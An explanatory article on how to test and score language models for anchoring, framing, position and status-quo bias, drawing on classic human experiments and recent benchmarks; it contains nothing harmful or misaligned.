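# Testing Language Models for Anchoring, Framing, Position and Status-Quo Bias

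## The four biases and the human experiments behind them

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer the same question differently when only its presentation changes. Decades ago, psychologists ran experiments that showed the same inconsistency in people, and researchers now use those experiments to test models. Four of the biases they test for are position bias, anchoring, framing and status-quo bias.

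A simple example is *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (Yazan, 2026), which showed four models pairs of qualities, such as honesty and pride, and asked which one a future update should improve. The models had to answer A or B. Yazan then swapped the two qualities and asked again. Among pairs that produced a usable choice, the winner changed in 46.2% for Claude-Sonnet-5, 43.8% for Qwen3.8-27B, 19.8% for Gemma4-31B and 18.8% for GPT-5.6-Terra.

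Some of those flips may be due to chance, since each pair appeared only once in each order under a given wording. But Yazan also scored how strongly each model favoured one slot, from 0 (no preference) to 1 (always the same slot). Claude-Sonnet-5 scored 0.45 and GPT-5.6-Terra 0.07, so Claude-Sonnet-5's flips seem to come mostly from a consistent preference for one slot, while GPT-5.6-Terra's went in both directions and largely cancelled out.

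### What the four biases are

Suppose a company asks a model which of two couriers it should use.

Position bias is a tendency to favour an option because of its place in the list, such as picking whichever courier comes first. Label bias is a tendency to favour an option because of its letter or number, regardless of its place. Yazan's test can't distinguish between the two because the first quality always had the label A.

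A framing effect is a change in answer between two descriptions of the same facts. For example, a model shows a framing effect if its decision to recommend a courier depends on whether it reads "95% of parcels arrive on time" or "5% of parcels arrive late."

Status-quo bias is a tendency to favour an option because it is the current state of affairs. The test adds a status-quo label, such as "you currently use courier B", and measures whether the share of answers that pick B rises. A default is slightly different because it is already selected, or takes effect, if the chooser does nothing, as when the contract with B renews automatically. *CogBias* (2026), a set of bias tests for models, groups status-quo bias with omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful failure to act less harshly than an equally harmful action. A model that sticks with a default could be showing either bias.

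Anchoring occurs when a number mentioned earlier, called the anchor, shifts a later estimate towards it. For example, a tester asks the model whether a courier's yearly bill will be above or below £90,000, then asks for its own estimate. The model shows anchoring if that estimate is higher than it would have been after a question about £10,000.

In all four biases, a feature that is irrelevant to the right answer changes the answer. This violates a rule that decision theorists call invariance. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman stated it as "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference". Two descriptions count as the same problem if the decision maker, on reflection, would see them that way. By then, theorists had abandoned other axioms of rational choice that experiments contradicted, but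 everybody still accepted invariance. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), the economists Samuelson and Zeckhauser drew the same conclusion about lists of options, that neither their order nor their labels should affect the choice.

The rule applies only if the feature is irrelevant, and many tests can be challenged on this point. If changing couriers costs money, staying with B may be the right choice. A number in a question may be a hint from someone who knows the answer. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) found that anchors did not affect the answers of the model gpt-oss-120B to general-knowledge questions, but that its answers about invented commodities roughly repeated the anchor. Bose concedes that the second result may not be a bias, since the anchor was the only information the model had.

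"Bias" in AI more often means social bias, which is a separate subject. A test for social bias changes a detail about a person's identity, such as the name on a job application, and checks whether the model treats groups of people differently. The tests discussed here keep the people and the facts the same.

A plain error need not violate invariance. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia in every order and wording is wrong but invariant. Invariance can also fail where there is no right answer, as it does when answers flip on Yazan's pairs. A model can be accurate and still be open to influence. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) put nine trick questions, each with a tempting wrong answer, to a decision model called Jev, which answered correctly in all 500 attempts. Yet when the prompt for a shoplifting case opened with the total of two dice, Jev's responses shifted in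 the direction found in people.

### The human experiments

In the classic anchoring experiment, Tversky and Kahneman (1974, *Judgment under Uncertainty*) asked people to estimate percentages, such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The experimenters first spun a wheel of fortune in front of them to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the true value was higher or lower than that number, then gave an estimate. On the United Nations question, the group that got 10 gave a median estimate of 25, and the group that got 65 gave a median of 45. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

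Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the number in front of them and adjust too little, though this may be only part of the explanation. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) describes anchoring as one of the best-established phenomena in psychology but says that nobody fully understands why it happens.

To compare anchoring across questions one needs a common scale, because a shift of 20 percentage points and a shift of 900 miles can't simply be averaged. In 1995 Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, supplied a method. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which rebuilds classic studies for use with models, gives the details. The participants were 156 students at Berkeley. A calibration group of 53 estimated 15 uncertain quantities with no anchor in sight. The researchers then took the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates as the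 low and high anchors, so that each anchor was off-centre but not absurd. The other 103 students judged whether each quantity was above or below an anchor and then gave their own estimate. The anchoring index is the gap between the estimates divided by the gap between the anchors:

anchoring index = (median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

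The anchoring index is 0 when the anchors have no effect and 1 when the estimates move as far as the anchors do. For the wheel of fortune, it is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36. *What have I just done?* describes one of the Berkeley questions, which was about the length of the Mississippi and used anchors of 70 and 2,000 miles. If the two groups' medians had been 600 and 1,565 miles (invented figures), the index would be 965 / 1,930, or 0.5.

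Bose takes about 0.49 as the human anchoring index. This value is useful for comparison, but it varies between studies. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) measured an average index of about 0.45 for GPT-4, compared it with a human study that had found 0.61, and concluded that people are easier to anchor than the model. If it had used 0.49 instead, GPT-4 would have seemed almost as easy to anchor as people.

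The standard framing experiment is the disease problem. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) told students that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and asked them to choose between two programmes. In the gain version, which 152 students read, the first programme would save 200 people for certain, and the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the certain option. In the loss version, which 155 other students read, 400 people would die for certain under the first programme, and the second carried a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

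The programmes are the same in both versions, and the gamble and the certain option each save 200 lives on average, because the gamble has a one-in-three chance of saving 600. Changing only the wording shifted the share of people choosing the certain option by 50 percentage points. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people avoid risk when they see outcomes as gains and seek it when they see them as losses. Expertise gave little protection, since university faculty and physicians showed the same reversal.

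Order effects have no founding experiment of this kind, and no single human figure to compare models with. Survey researchers distinguish primacy effects, where respondents favour the first options in a list, from recency effects, where they favour the last. *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2024) summarises the human evidence as a general preference for the top of the list, and reports that models lean the same way in many studies. Most experimenters treat order as a nuisance and shuffle the options to cancel it out, as Samuelson and Zeckhauser did with the neutral versions of their questions.

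Their status-quo experiments used a questionnaire that 486 students filled in. One question concerned an inheritance from a great-uncle. In the neutral version the student inherits money and chooses among four investments. In the status-quo version a large part of the inheritance already sits in one of the four, and the text adds that the costs of switching are insignificant. That addition removes the obvious good reason for staying put. Municipal bonds attracted 32% of students in the neutral version, 47% when the bonds were the existing investment, and 21% when something else was. The groups were small (28, 19 and 92 students), but most of the other questions showed the same ordering. Pooling them, Samuelson and Zeckhauser fitted two lines:

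share when the option is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × neutral share

share when another option is the status quo = 0.83 × neutral share

Making one of two equally popular options the status quo therefore raises its share from 50% to about 59%. With four equally popular options, the status quo's share rises from 25% to 38.5%. Unpopular options gain the most in relative terms. An option that 9% of people would choose from a neutral list gets about 25% when it is the status quo.

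In the status-quo versions, the current option always came first, so a preference for the top of the list could account for part of the gap. But the basic finding has held up reasonably well. *Revisiting status quo bias* repeated four of the questions in two experiments with just over 300 participants each, with the analysis fixed in advance, and found strong support in three.

The biases also overlap. In another of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questions, students divided scarce water between a town and its farmers after reading how much the previous commissioner had given the town. When that figure was 100,000 acre-feet, they gave the town 153,000 on average, and when it was 300,000, they gave it 200,000. The old allocation was both the status quo and an anchor. The averages differed by 47,000 and the anchors by 200,000, so the anchoring index, computed here from means, is about 0.24.

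### How a model produces an answer

A prompt is all the text a model receives before it answers, including the question, the options and any instructions. Many prompts also have a system message, which sets general rules. Yazan used one to tell the model that there was no right answer and that nothing was being scored.

Models have an advantage over human subjects because they remember nothing from earlier conversations, provided the memory features of some chat products are off. Samuelson and Zeckhauser never showed a student two versions of the same question, because the student might have remembered the first. With a model, a researcher can test both versions of an item (one test question or scenario) in separate conversations and compare the answers. The control and treatment versions differ only in the feature suspected of causing bias. In the anchoring items of *A Comprehensive Evaluation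 of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), for example, both versions ask for an estimate, but the treatment version first tells the model to compare the quantity with a given number. The drawback of using models as subjects is that their training data may include accounts of the original experiments.

A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. This draw is called sampling, and it is why the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. If option A has score *a*, option B has score *b* and the temperature is *T*, the probability of answering A is

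P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)/T))

Lowering the temperature makes the top-scoring token more likely, and at temperature 0 the model always picks it. Suppose A scores 1.0 higher than B on two items in the original order, and swapping the options changes that difference to 0.2 on one item and −0.2 on the other.

| Temperature | P(A), lead of 1.0 | P(A), lead of 0.2 | P(A), lead of −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
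| 1 | 73% | 55% | 45% |
| 0.7 | 81% | 57% | 43% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The swap moved the two items' scores by similar amounts, but at temperature 0 the first item appears to have no position bias and the second appears to be decided entirely by position. Invariance in a model is therefore best defined by probabilities, with each answer having the same probability under both versions. A researcher can estimate those probabilities by asking many times at a temperature above 0, or can read the token probabilities directly where the provider makes them available. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) reads them directly for the African-countries question and checks whether the probability distribution over possible numbers shifts upward when a high anchor replaces a low one.

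Position bias also depends on whether the model reasons before answering. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model for intermediate steps, often with just the phrase "Let's think step by step". Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, tested this on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam with four options per question. They put the correct answer first in every question, then second, and so on, and recorded the gap between a model's best and worst scores. For the small model Qwen3-1.7B, adding the phrase cut that gap from 15.3 points to 5.1.

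Reasoning models are trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, though users can switch this off on many current models, as Yazan did. Li and colleagues call such models nearly immune to position bias, and *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) cites a recent finding that they are also largely insensitive to gain-loss framing. But *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to pick an original research proposal over a tampered one, and found that they often chose correctly in one order and not in the other. Even when a model was right both times, the order often changed how long it reasoned and how confident it said it was. Models may be more consistent on exam questions with a clear answer than in close comparisons of two similar texts.

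### Where the biases matter

Position bias can distort benchmark scores. In Li and colleagues' test, Qwen3-1.7B lost 56.9 points when the correct answer moved from A to B, with five worked examples in the prompt and no reasoning. GPT-5.2's gaps ranged from 2.2 to 8.1 points across four ways of prompting. MMLU normally spreads its correct answers evenly over the four letters, which reduces the effect on published scores, but a few points can still separate models ranked next to each other on a leaderboard. The *Tampered ML* problem also arises every time a model judge, a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other models, compares two answers. A developer who trusts the verdict may keep the worse system.

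These biases affect people more directly when a model advises them or acts for them. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) stated the same odds as gains and as losses in high-stakes decisions. The category of the recommendation changed in 32.41% of cases, but it switched between yes and no in only 0.63%. Most changes were between a definite answer and a noncommittal one. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, let AI agents shop in a mock online store with products in random positions. All three models they compared, which were current in 2025, favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the first column and Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two. When Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, that model's preference moved from the bottom row to the top.

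## Building a paired test and scoring it

In a paired test, the tester scores the difference between a model's answers to the control and treatment versions of an item. The answer to a single version shows very little, because a model that gives 80% of a budget to a project after reading the number 87 might have given it 80% anyway.

Most of the choices a tester faces come up in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, a 2024 benchmark by Simon Malberg and three colleagues at the Technical University of Munich. They ran its 30,000 tests, which cover 30 biases in 200 management scenarios, on 20 models from that year. The 30 biases include anchoring, framing and status-quo bias but not position bias, though the team took steps to stop option order from distorting the results.

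### Writing the two versions

The tester first chooses the feature and writes down which way it should shift the answer if the bias exists. In one example from the anchoring test of Malberg and colleagues, the model plays a marketing manager allocating a budget to promote a new telephone service. The control version contains the question "Which allocation level do you choose for this purpose?" The treatment version adds another question before it: "Do you intend to allocate more than 87% for this purpose?" Both versions offer the same 11 options, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. An anchored model should allocate more in the treatment version.

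This treatment adds both a number and an extra question. A question about allocating "more" might raise the answer regardless of the number it contained. Jacowitz and Kahneman avoided this problem by comparing a high anchor with a low one, so that both groups answered the extra question.

Some tests have no neutral version. For status-quo bias, Malberg and colleagues describe two options and label one of them as the status quo, then move the label to the other option in the second version. A model that prefers one option on its merits will pick it both times, while a model with status-quo bias will pick whichever option has the label. In their framing test, a manager rates something based on a percentage, which one version states positively (for example, 95% of parcels on time) and the other negatively (5% late).

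The two versions should also contain the same evidence, but in a few of the 30 pairs they do not. In the test for survivorship bias, the control version gives the share of good and of bad candidates who have some characteristic, such as 93% and 92%. The treatment version leaves out the figure for the bad candidates. A reader who sees only the 93% cannot know that the characteristic is useless, so rating it as more important is not clearly a mistake. The test for the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event likely because examples come easily to mind, has a similar weakness. Its treatment version mentions a recent case of the event, which is some evidence that the event is likely. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) reused 30 of the benchmark's tests, including five on availability, and describes the paired versions as carrying the same relevant information. That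 is true of the framing pairs but doubtful for the availability pairs.

### Filling the templates and checking the items

To produce 30,000 tests without writing each one by hand, Malberg and colleagues wrote a pair of templates with gaps for each of 30 biases. GPT-4o filled most of the gaps to suit a scenario, and a random generator supplied values such as the anchor. GPT-4o had also written the 200 scenarios, by naming eight management jobs in each of 25 industries and inventing a decision for each job. The researchers generated five tests for each combination of bias and scenario, for a total of 30 × 200 × 5 = 30,000.

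When the same gap appears in both templates, the program fills it in one and copies the text into the other. Otherwise, GPT-4o might describe the budget differently in each version, and the wording would become a second difference between them.

Templates let people control the sentence meant to cause the bias while varying the setting, which is useful because a result from one setting may not carry over to others. An earlier benchmark used a single scenario, student admissions. Its tests had an average similarity of 0.65, compared with 0.54 for the Munich benchmark, on a scale where 1 means that two tests are nearly identical in meaning. All 200 Munich scenarios still put the model in a manager's job, so they provide little evidence about bias in medical advice or shopping.

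Someone then has to read the items. Malberg and colleagues read 300 of them, ten for each bias, and found three with flaws that could affect the result. About 1% of the benchmark may therefore be faulty, but ten items are too few to establish that the tests for any single bias are sound. If a quarter of the tests for one bias were faulty, a sample of ten would include none of the faulty ones about 6% of the time.

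They also checked some rules with a program. One rule banned numbers from the text of the anchoring scenarios, and 98.4% of the tests met it. About 16 of the 1,000 anchoring tests therefore have a stray number in both versions, so even the control version contains a possible anchor.

These checks compare the finished text with the template, so they can't reveal a fault in the template itself. The team reviewed the designs in several rounds until all four agreed on every one, but at least one error seems to have survived. In the test for loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, the model chooses between two options:

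- a certain gain of *a*
- a gamble with an even chance of winning λ*a* or losing *a*, where λ is greater than 2

Malberg and colleagues count a consistent preference for the certain gain as loss aversion, reasoning that the gamble pays more on average. The gamble's average value is (λ − 1)*a*/2, which exceeds *a* only when λ is above 3. With *a* = $100 and λ = 2.5, the gamble is worth $75 on average. Taking the certain $100 is then the more profitable choice, but the test would score a model that consistently does so as biased. Checking the arithmetic of one finished item for each bias would catch this sort of mistake.

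Malberg and colleagues decided against using a model judge to check items, because such judges are inconsistent and have their own biases. More recent projects do use them. *Is General-Purpose AI Reasoning Sensitive to Data-Induced Cognitive Biases?* (2025) generated dilemmas about software engineering and checked them with a logic program and a model judge. Human evaluators then found that 88–99% of the results were correct on average. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026), which places the biased statement in an earlier message from the user, had a jury of three models check that each message sounded natural and expressed the intended bias cleanly. At least two of the three had to identify the bias without being told what it was. The jury never judged the tested model's replies, which limits the effect of its errors. Even so, the paper recommends that future work test models that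 are independent of the jury.

### Collecting the answers

Each version goes to the model in a separate call. Malberg and colleagues collected each answer in two steps. They first told the model to select exactly one option, but let it reason freely before choosing. They then gave a fresh copy of the same model only that written answer and the list of options, and asked it to extract the option number. Running both versions of 30,000 tests on 20 models produced 1.2 million answers for just under $800.

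They asked each version once, at temperature 0. Kraishan used only five tests for each of six biases but collected ten answers to each version at temperature 1. Running many tests once each shows whether an effect holds across settings, while repeating a few tests shows how stable each answer is. However, a result based on five tests may depend heavily on which five they are.

To control for option order, Malberg and colleagues reversed the list in a random half of the tests. If a model favours the top of the list, its answers shift towards 0% in one half and towards 100% in the other. These shifts roughly cancel in the average but still affect individual tests. To get a score for each item that is free of this effect, a tester must show every version in both orders, which doubles the number of calls.

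Some answers can't be scored. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model that Malberg and colleagues tested, failed to choose an option in 33% of tests. Kraishan extracted a usable answer 99.4% of the time. But one model, Qwen3-Instruct, gave a quantity such as a percentage instead of an option number in 7.2% of its responses, mostly in the anchoring tests.

Kraishan's program accepted only numbers that matched an option, so it could not mistake an anchor of 74, repeated from the prompt, for the model's choice. But such a check can't resolve every case. On a list where option 1 is 0%, a bare "10" could mean option 10, which is 90%, or an allocation of 10%. Testers should also count failures separately for the control and treatment versions. If the treatment makes a model refuse more often, the remaining answers no longer form matched pairs.

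### Three ways to score the difference

Suppose the options are numbered from 1 to *n*. The simplest score divides the shift by the length of the scale, and Kraishan uses it in this form:

s = k × (treatment mean − control mean) / (n − 1)

The tester sets k to +1 or −1 so that a positive score always means a shift in the direction found in people. A high anchor should raise the answer, so k is +1. In the framing test, the treatment version uses the negative description, which should lower the rating, so k is −1. On a list that runs from 0% to 100%, a score of 0.2 is a shift of 20 percentage points. *CogBias* reports its results on the Munich tests in percentage points.

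Malberg and colleagues divide by the larger of the two answers instead. In the form they use most often, their metric is:

m = k × (control answer − treatment answer) / (larger of the two answers)

A more general form of the score measures how far each answer is from a reference option, which the designer sets for each test, and then compares the two distances.

The last score ignores distance and counts choices. The tester names a target option and calculates:

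d = share choosing the target in the treatment version − share choosing it in the control version

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) uses this formula to measure the certainty effect, a preference for a sure outcome over a risky one that is worth more. The model T5 scored 0.17 after fine-tuning, meaning the share of answers choosing the target was 17 percentage points higher in the treatment version than in the control. Applying the same formula to the disease problem, with the certain option as the target and the loss version as the control, gives Tversky and Kahneman's students a score of 0.72 − 0.22 = 0.50.

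The three scores can give different results for the same answers. The table shows three moves on an 11-option list, each two steps up. It assumes the model gives the same answer every time, and it counts option 6 or above as the target.

| Control answer → treatment answer | s | Size of m | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 → 5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 5 → 7 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 1 |
| 9 → 11 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0 |

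The moves from 3 to 5 and from 9 to 11 cover the same distance, but *m* is more than twice as large for the first because it divides by 5 rather than 11. Dividing by the answer makes sense for prices, where going from £10 to £20 is a bigger change than going from £90 to £100. It makes less sense for option numbers, because their starting point is arbitrary. If the same options were numbered from 0 to 10, the first move would be from 2 to 4 and would score 0.50. Any move away from option 0 would score the maximum of 1.

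Reversing the list causes the same problem. The allocations numbered 3 and 5 become 9 and 7, and the size of *m* falls from 0.40 to 0.22, while *s* only changes sign. A tester who reverses the options has to convert every answer back to one numbering before calculating *m*.

The target score suits questions with two or three distinct options, such as which courier to hire. On a long scale, it depends too much on where the tester sets the cutoff, as the jump from 0 to 1 in the table shows. For most rating scales, *s* is the better choice. It assumes that every step on the scale is the same size, so going from "likely" to "very likely" counts as much as crossing the midpoint, but *m* assumes this too. For open numerical estimates, the anchoring index serves a similar purpose.

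Scores from different formulas aren't comparable. The anchoring tests average 0.39 in Malberg and colleagues' results and 0.16 in Kraishan's. The newer models in Kraishan's study may be less prone to anchoring, but the different formula could account for much of the gap.

The sign of k also has to change when a tester switches between the formulas for *m* and *s*, because the first subtracts the treatment answer from the control answer and the second does the opposite. The tester can easily check the sign by inventing a respondent who plainly shows the bias and confirming that the score is positive.

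Published results on framing give a reason to do this. Malberg and colleagues report an average of +0.41, but Kraishan found −0.34 on five of the same tests. Kraishan suggests that repeated sampling, the choice of items or the newer models could explain the difference. A value of k carried over from the older formula could also reverse the sign, although Kraishan reports setting the signs so that a positive score always means the human direction.

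### Signed scores, magnitude and the random chooser

A signed bias score records the direction and size of each shift, while bias magnitude records only the size. Suppose one model moves up two options on every item, while another moves up two on half the items and down two on the rest. On an 11-option list, both have an average magnitude of 0.2, but the signed average is 0.2 for the first model and 0 for the second. The first model has a consistent bias. The second may react to the feature differently on different items, or its answers may be unstable.

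To see how their metric behaves when there is no bias at all, Malberg and colleagues included an imaginary model that picks options at random. These are the averages over all 30 biases for that random chooser and some of the real models:

| | Signed average | Average magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Random chooser | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.10 | 0.31 |
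| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Published average | 0.13 | 0.36 |

The published average appears to include the random chooser as a 21st model. Without it, the average magnitude of the 20 real models is 0.35, and the signed average hardly changes.

The random chooser has no bias but a larger magnitude than every real model. Its two answers to a test usually differ by chance. Half of those differences are positive and half are negative, so they cancel out in the signed scores but add up in the magnitude, which is calculated without the sign.

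An average magnitude of 0.35 therefore doesn't show how biased the 20 models were, because it combines real bias with answers that change for no particular reason. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't solve this, because a trivial rewording can still change a close decision. The models all score between 0.30 and 0.40, and some of the differences may reflect how steady a model's answers are. This also applies to Malberg and colleagues' finding, based on magnitude, that Gemini 1.5 Pro is the least biased of the highly capable models.

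A random chooser's signed average would be zero on any score that subtracts one version from the other, including *s* and *d*. Malberg and colleagues present this property as a strength of their metric, *m*, but it is no reason to prefer *m* to the other scores.

The noise in a magnitude also depends on how many answers the tester averages. On an 11-option list, a random chooser who answers each version once has an average magnitude of 0.36 on the *s* scale. With ten answers to each version, as in Kraishan's study, the average falls to about 0.11. A magnitude of 0.15 would therefore be unremarkable with one answer per version but could be meaningful with ten.

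Real models answer more consistently than a random chooser, so the model's own noise is a more useful baseline. To measure it, the tester runs the control version twice and scores the two sets of answers against each other as if one were the treatment. If control against control gives a magnitude of 0.08 and control against treatment gives 0.09 (invented figures), the feature has had almost no effect.

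Percentages also need to be compared with the rate that random answers would produce. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) reports that models behaved in line with a bias in 17.8–57.3% of instances. If a test counts every shift in the expected direction as biased, a model choosing at random from 11 options would appear biased in 45% of pairs.

The scoring formula also has to use the correct chance baseline. *CogBias* found that three models picked the first option in 77–79% of opinion questions, against 36.8% expected by chance. It converts this rate into a position-independence score, 1 − 2 × |rate − 0.5|, which is meant to be 1 for an unbiased model. The formula assumes a 50% baseline, which is right for questions with two options, but here a model that picked the first option at the chance rate of 36.8% would score only 0.74.

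Signed scores can mislead when a tester averages over different biases. In Malberg and colleagues' results, 24 of the 30 biases had a positive average, but two had strongly negative ones: status-quo bias and the disposition effect, the tendency to sell investments that have gained value and keep those that have lost it. An overall score of 0.13 combines all of these, and a model could get it from many small biases or from a few large ones that partly cancel. Even within one bias, a signed average of zero can result from large shifts in opposite directions on different items. The most informative report gives a signed score for each bias, along with the magnitude and its noise baseline.

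A low score on both measures can also come from a model that isn't really answering the question. Llama 3.2 1B had the lowest signed average and the lowest magnitude of the 20 models, but it also failed to answer a third of the tests. In the anchoring test, a model that chose option 4 every time would have a perfect score.

### Options, token probabilities and free text

The scoring described so far uses the option a model picks, which at temperature 0 can be a poor guide to the underlying probabilities. Malberg and colleagues suggest, for future work, scoring the probabilities instead. To do this, the tester multiplies each option number by its probability, adds up the results to get an expected answer, and puts that into the formula for *s*.

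Take two items on an 11-option list where the model wavers between options 5 and 6. The probabilities below are invented.

| | Probability of option 6, control | Probability of option 6, treatment | s from chosen option | s from probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 45% | 55% | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Item 2 | 5% | 45% | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The treatment had four times as much effect on item 2, but the chosen options show an effect only on item 1. These errors tend to average out over hundreds of items, but they can decide the result of a small test.

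Token probabilities can also mislead. Some models split numbers into single digits, so options 1, 10 and 11 all begin with the same token, and a tester who reads only the first token will confuse them. When a model reasons before answering, the probability of the final token depends on that reasoning, which has often already settled on an option, so the probability is close to 100%. The model might have produced different reasoning and chosen another option, and the tester can only measure that uncertainty by sampling many complete answers. For reasoning models, averaging repeated answers, as Kraishan did, is usually the practical choice.

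Forcing the model to choose from a list makes scoring easy, but it removes answers that a real user might get, such as a refusal or "it depends". Most of the changes in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* were to or from a noncommittal answer, so a test that accepted only yes or no would have missed them. A list can also distort numerical estimates. If the options are in steps of ten and the model picks the nearest one, allocations of 34% in one version and 36% in the other become 30% and 40%, while allocations of 36% and 44% both become 40%.

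Free-text answers avoid these problems but have to be classified, usually by a model judge when there are thousands of them. The tester should hide from the judge which version each answer came from, because that information may bias its classifications toward the expected result. The extraction step that Malberg and colleagues used comes close to this, since the model received the answer and the options but not the scenario. An answer can still reveal its version by mentioning the anchor, so a person should check a sample of the judge's classifications from each version.

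## Testing order effects on questions with a correct answer

When a question has a correct answer, a tester can measure position bias by comparing the model's accuracy as the correct option moves through the list. A model that knows the answer should choose it wherever it appears. If the model scores worse when the correct option comes last, the order of the options is affecting the result.

### The basic test

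Suppose the test consists of four-option questions, with the options labelled A to D.

1. Put the correct option first in every question, ask the model all of them in separate conversations, and record its accuracy.
2. Repeat with the correct option second, then third, then fourth.
3. Subtract the lowest of the four accuracies from the highest.

If a model scores 82%, 74%, 73% and 71% across four positions (invented figures), its mean accuracy is 75% and its gap is 11 points. The mean is a fair estimate of how well the model does because it weights each position equally.

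An ordinary benchmark shows each question in only one order, so a model's score depends on where the correct answers are placed. If 40% of them are in first place and 20% in each of the other places, the same model scores 0.4 × 82 + 0.2 × (74 + 73 + 71) = 76.4%, which is 1.4 points above its 75% average across positions solely because of the answer key. Tests written by models are especially likely to have uneven keys. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that LLaMA models tended to put the correct answer at A and Qwen3 models at B, while nearly all models put it at D too rarely.

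Chance alone also produces a gap between the highest and lowest of the four accuracies. For example, a model might always get 400 of 500 questions right and have a 50% chance on each of the other 100, whatever the order. It would have no position bias, but its expected gap would be about 2 percentage points. To estimate the noise level for a real model, the tester can run the same order four times and calculate the gap between the best and worst runs.

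A small accuracy gap between orders doesn't prove that order has no effect. If moving the correct option from A to B makes the model get ten more questions wrong but corrects its answers to ten others, its accuracy stays the same. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) therefore also reports the flip rate, which is the share of questions where the model's chosen option changes between orders. In one example, the question was which type of energy a radiator gives off. The small model Phi-3-mini answered A in all four orders tested, so it was right only when "heat" came first.

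If a model's answer to a question flips between orders, at least one of its answers is wrong. With four orders, the flip rate therefore can't exceed 4 × (1 − mean accuracy), so a model with 95% accuracy can flip on at most 20% of questions. This means an easy test may hide a bias. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) describes an experiment by Tamba on four commercial models, where position bias was detectable only when accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%.

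Many papers report a single bias score based on how unevenly the model's answers fall on the letters. Ok and colleagues prove that one such score, the standard deviation of the letters' shares, is the product of two quantities:

uneven letter choice = flip rate × positional skew

The positional skew is the same standard deviation, calculated only for the questions that flip. When every option appears equally often in every position, the score equals the flip rate multiplied by the positional skew. A model that flips on 40% of questions with a skew of 0.05 therefore scores 0.02, and so does a model that flips on 10% with a skew of 0.20. The first model changes its answers more often, but the second has a stronger preference for particular letters.

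### Which orders to try

Four options can appear in 24 orders. Cyclic shifts use only four of them: ABCD, DABC, CDAB and BCDA, where each letter stands for the content of an option. Across these four orders, each option appears once in every position.

| Scheme | Orders per question | Calls for 500 questions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All orders | 24 | 12,000 | Cost |
| Cyclic shifts | 4 | 2,000 | Misses some changes that other orders cause |
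| One random shuffle | 1 | 500 | Can't show whether an answer would change |

The number of possible orders grows quickly as options are added. Five options have 120 orders, and ten have more than 3.6 million. Testing only the cyclic shifts reduces these to five and ten.

Ok and colleagues ran eight models through all 24 orders to see how much the cyclic shifts miss. The flip rate was 37.7% with the four shifts and 47.2% with all 24 orders. The results ranked almost identically by either rate, so cyclic shifts are good enough for most comparisons between models. They are less reliable for showing that the answer to an individual question is stable, because about one in ten answers that were stable under the cyclic shifts flipped under another balanced set of four orders.

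The order of the wrong options can also change a model's answer. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) shows a model switching from the correct answer, "Mickey Mouse", to "Bugs Bunny", even though the correct answer stayed in the same place. Cyclic shifts move all the options at once, so they can't show whether a change came from moving the right answer or the wrong ones.

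Testing four random orders reveals nearly as many flips as testing four cyclic shifts (35.7% in the same experiment), but with random orders an option may appear twice in one position and never in another. A model with no bias could then choose some letters more often than others because of the shuffle alone.

Shuffling only once is an even weaker test. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the American law school entrance exam, first in the original order and then shuffled once. GPT-5 scored 98.8% in the original order and 98.7% after the shuffle, while the much smaller DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B scored 56.7% and 57.5%. Ku concluded that none of the models had a position bias.

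Comparing total accuracy before and after a shuffle can't establish that a model has no position bias. If the correct answers are spread evenly in both versions, a model that strongly favours A scores about the same each time. Ku also used a more informative check, counting how often each model chose each letter, and found no significant departure from an even spread.

Ku's results also show why testers need to repeat questions. After the shuffle, the small DeepSeek model's answers changed from right to wrong on 150 questions and from wrong to right on 158. But when Ku asked it each question five times without reordering, it gave the same answer all five times on only 35% of the questions. Most of the changes after the shuffle could therefore be due to chance.

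### Separating position bias from label bias

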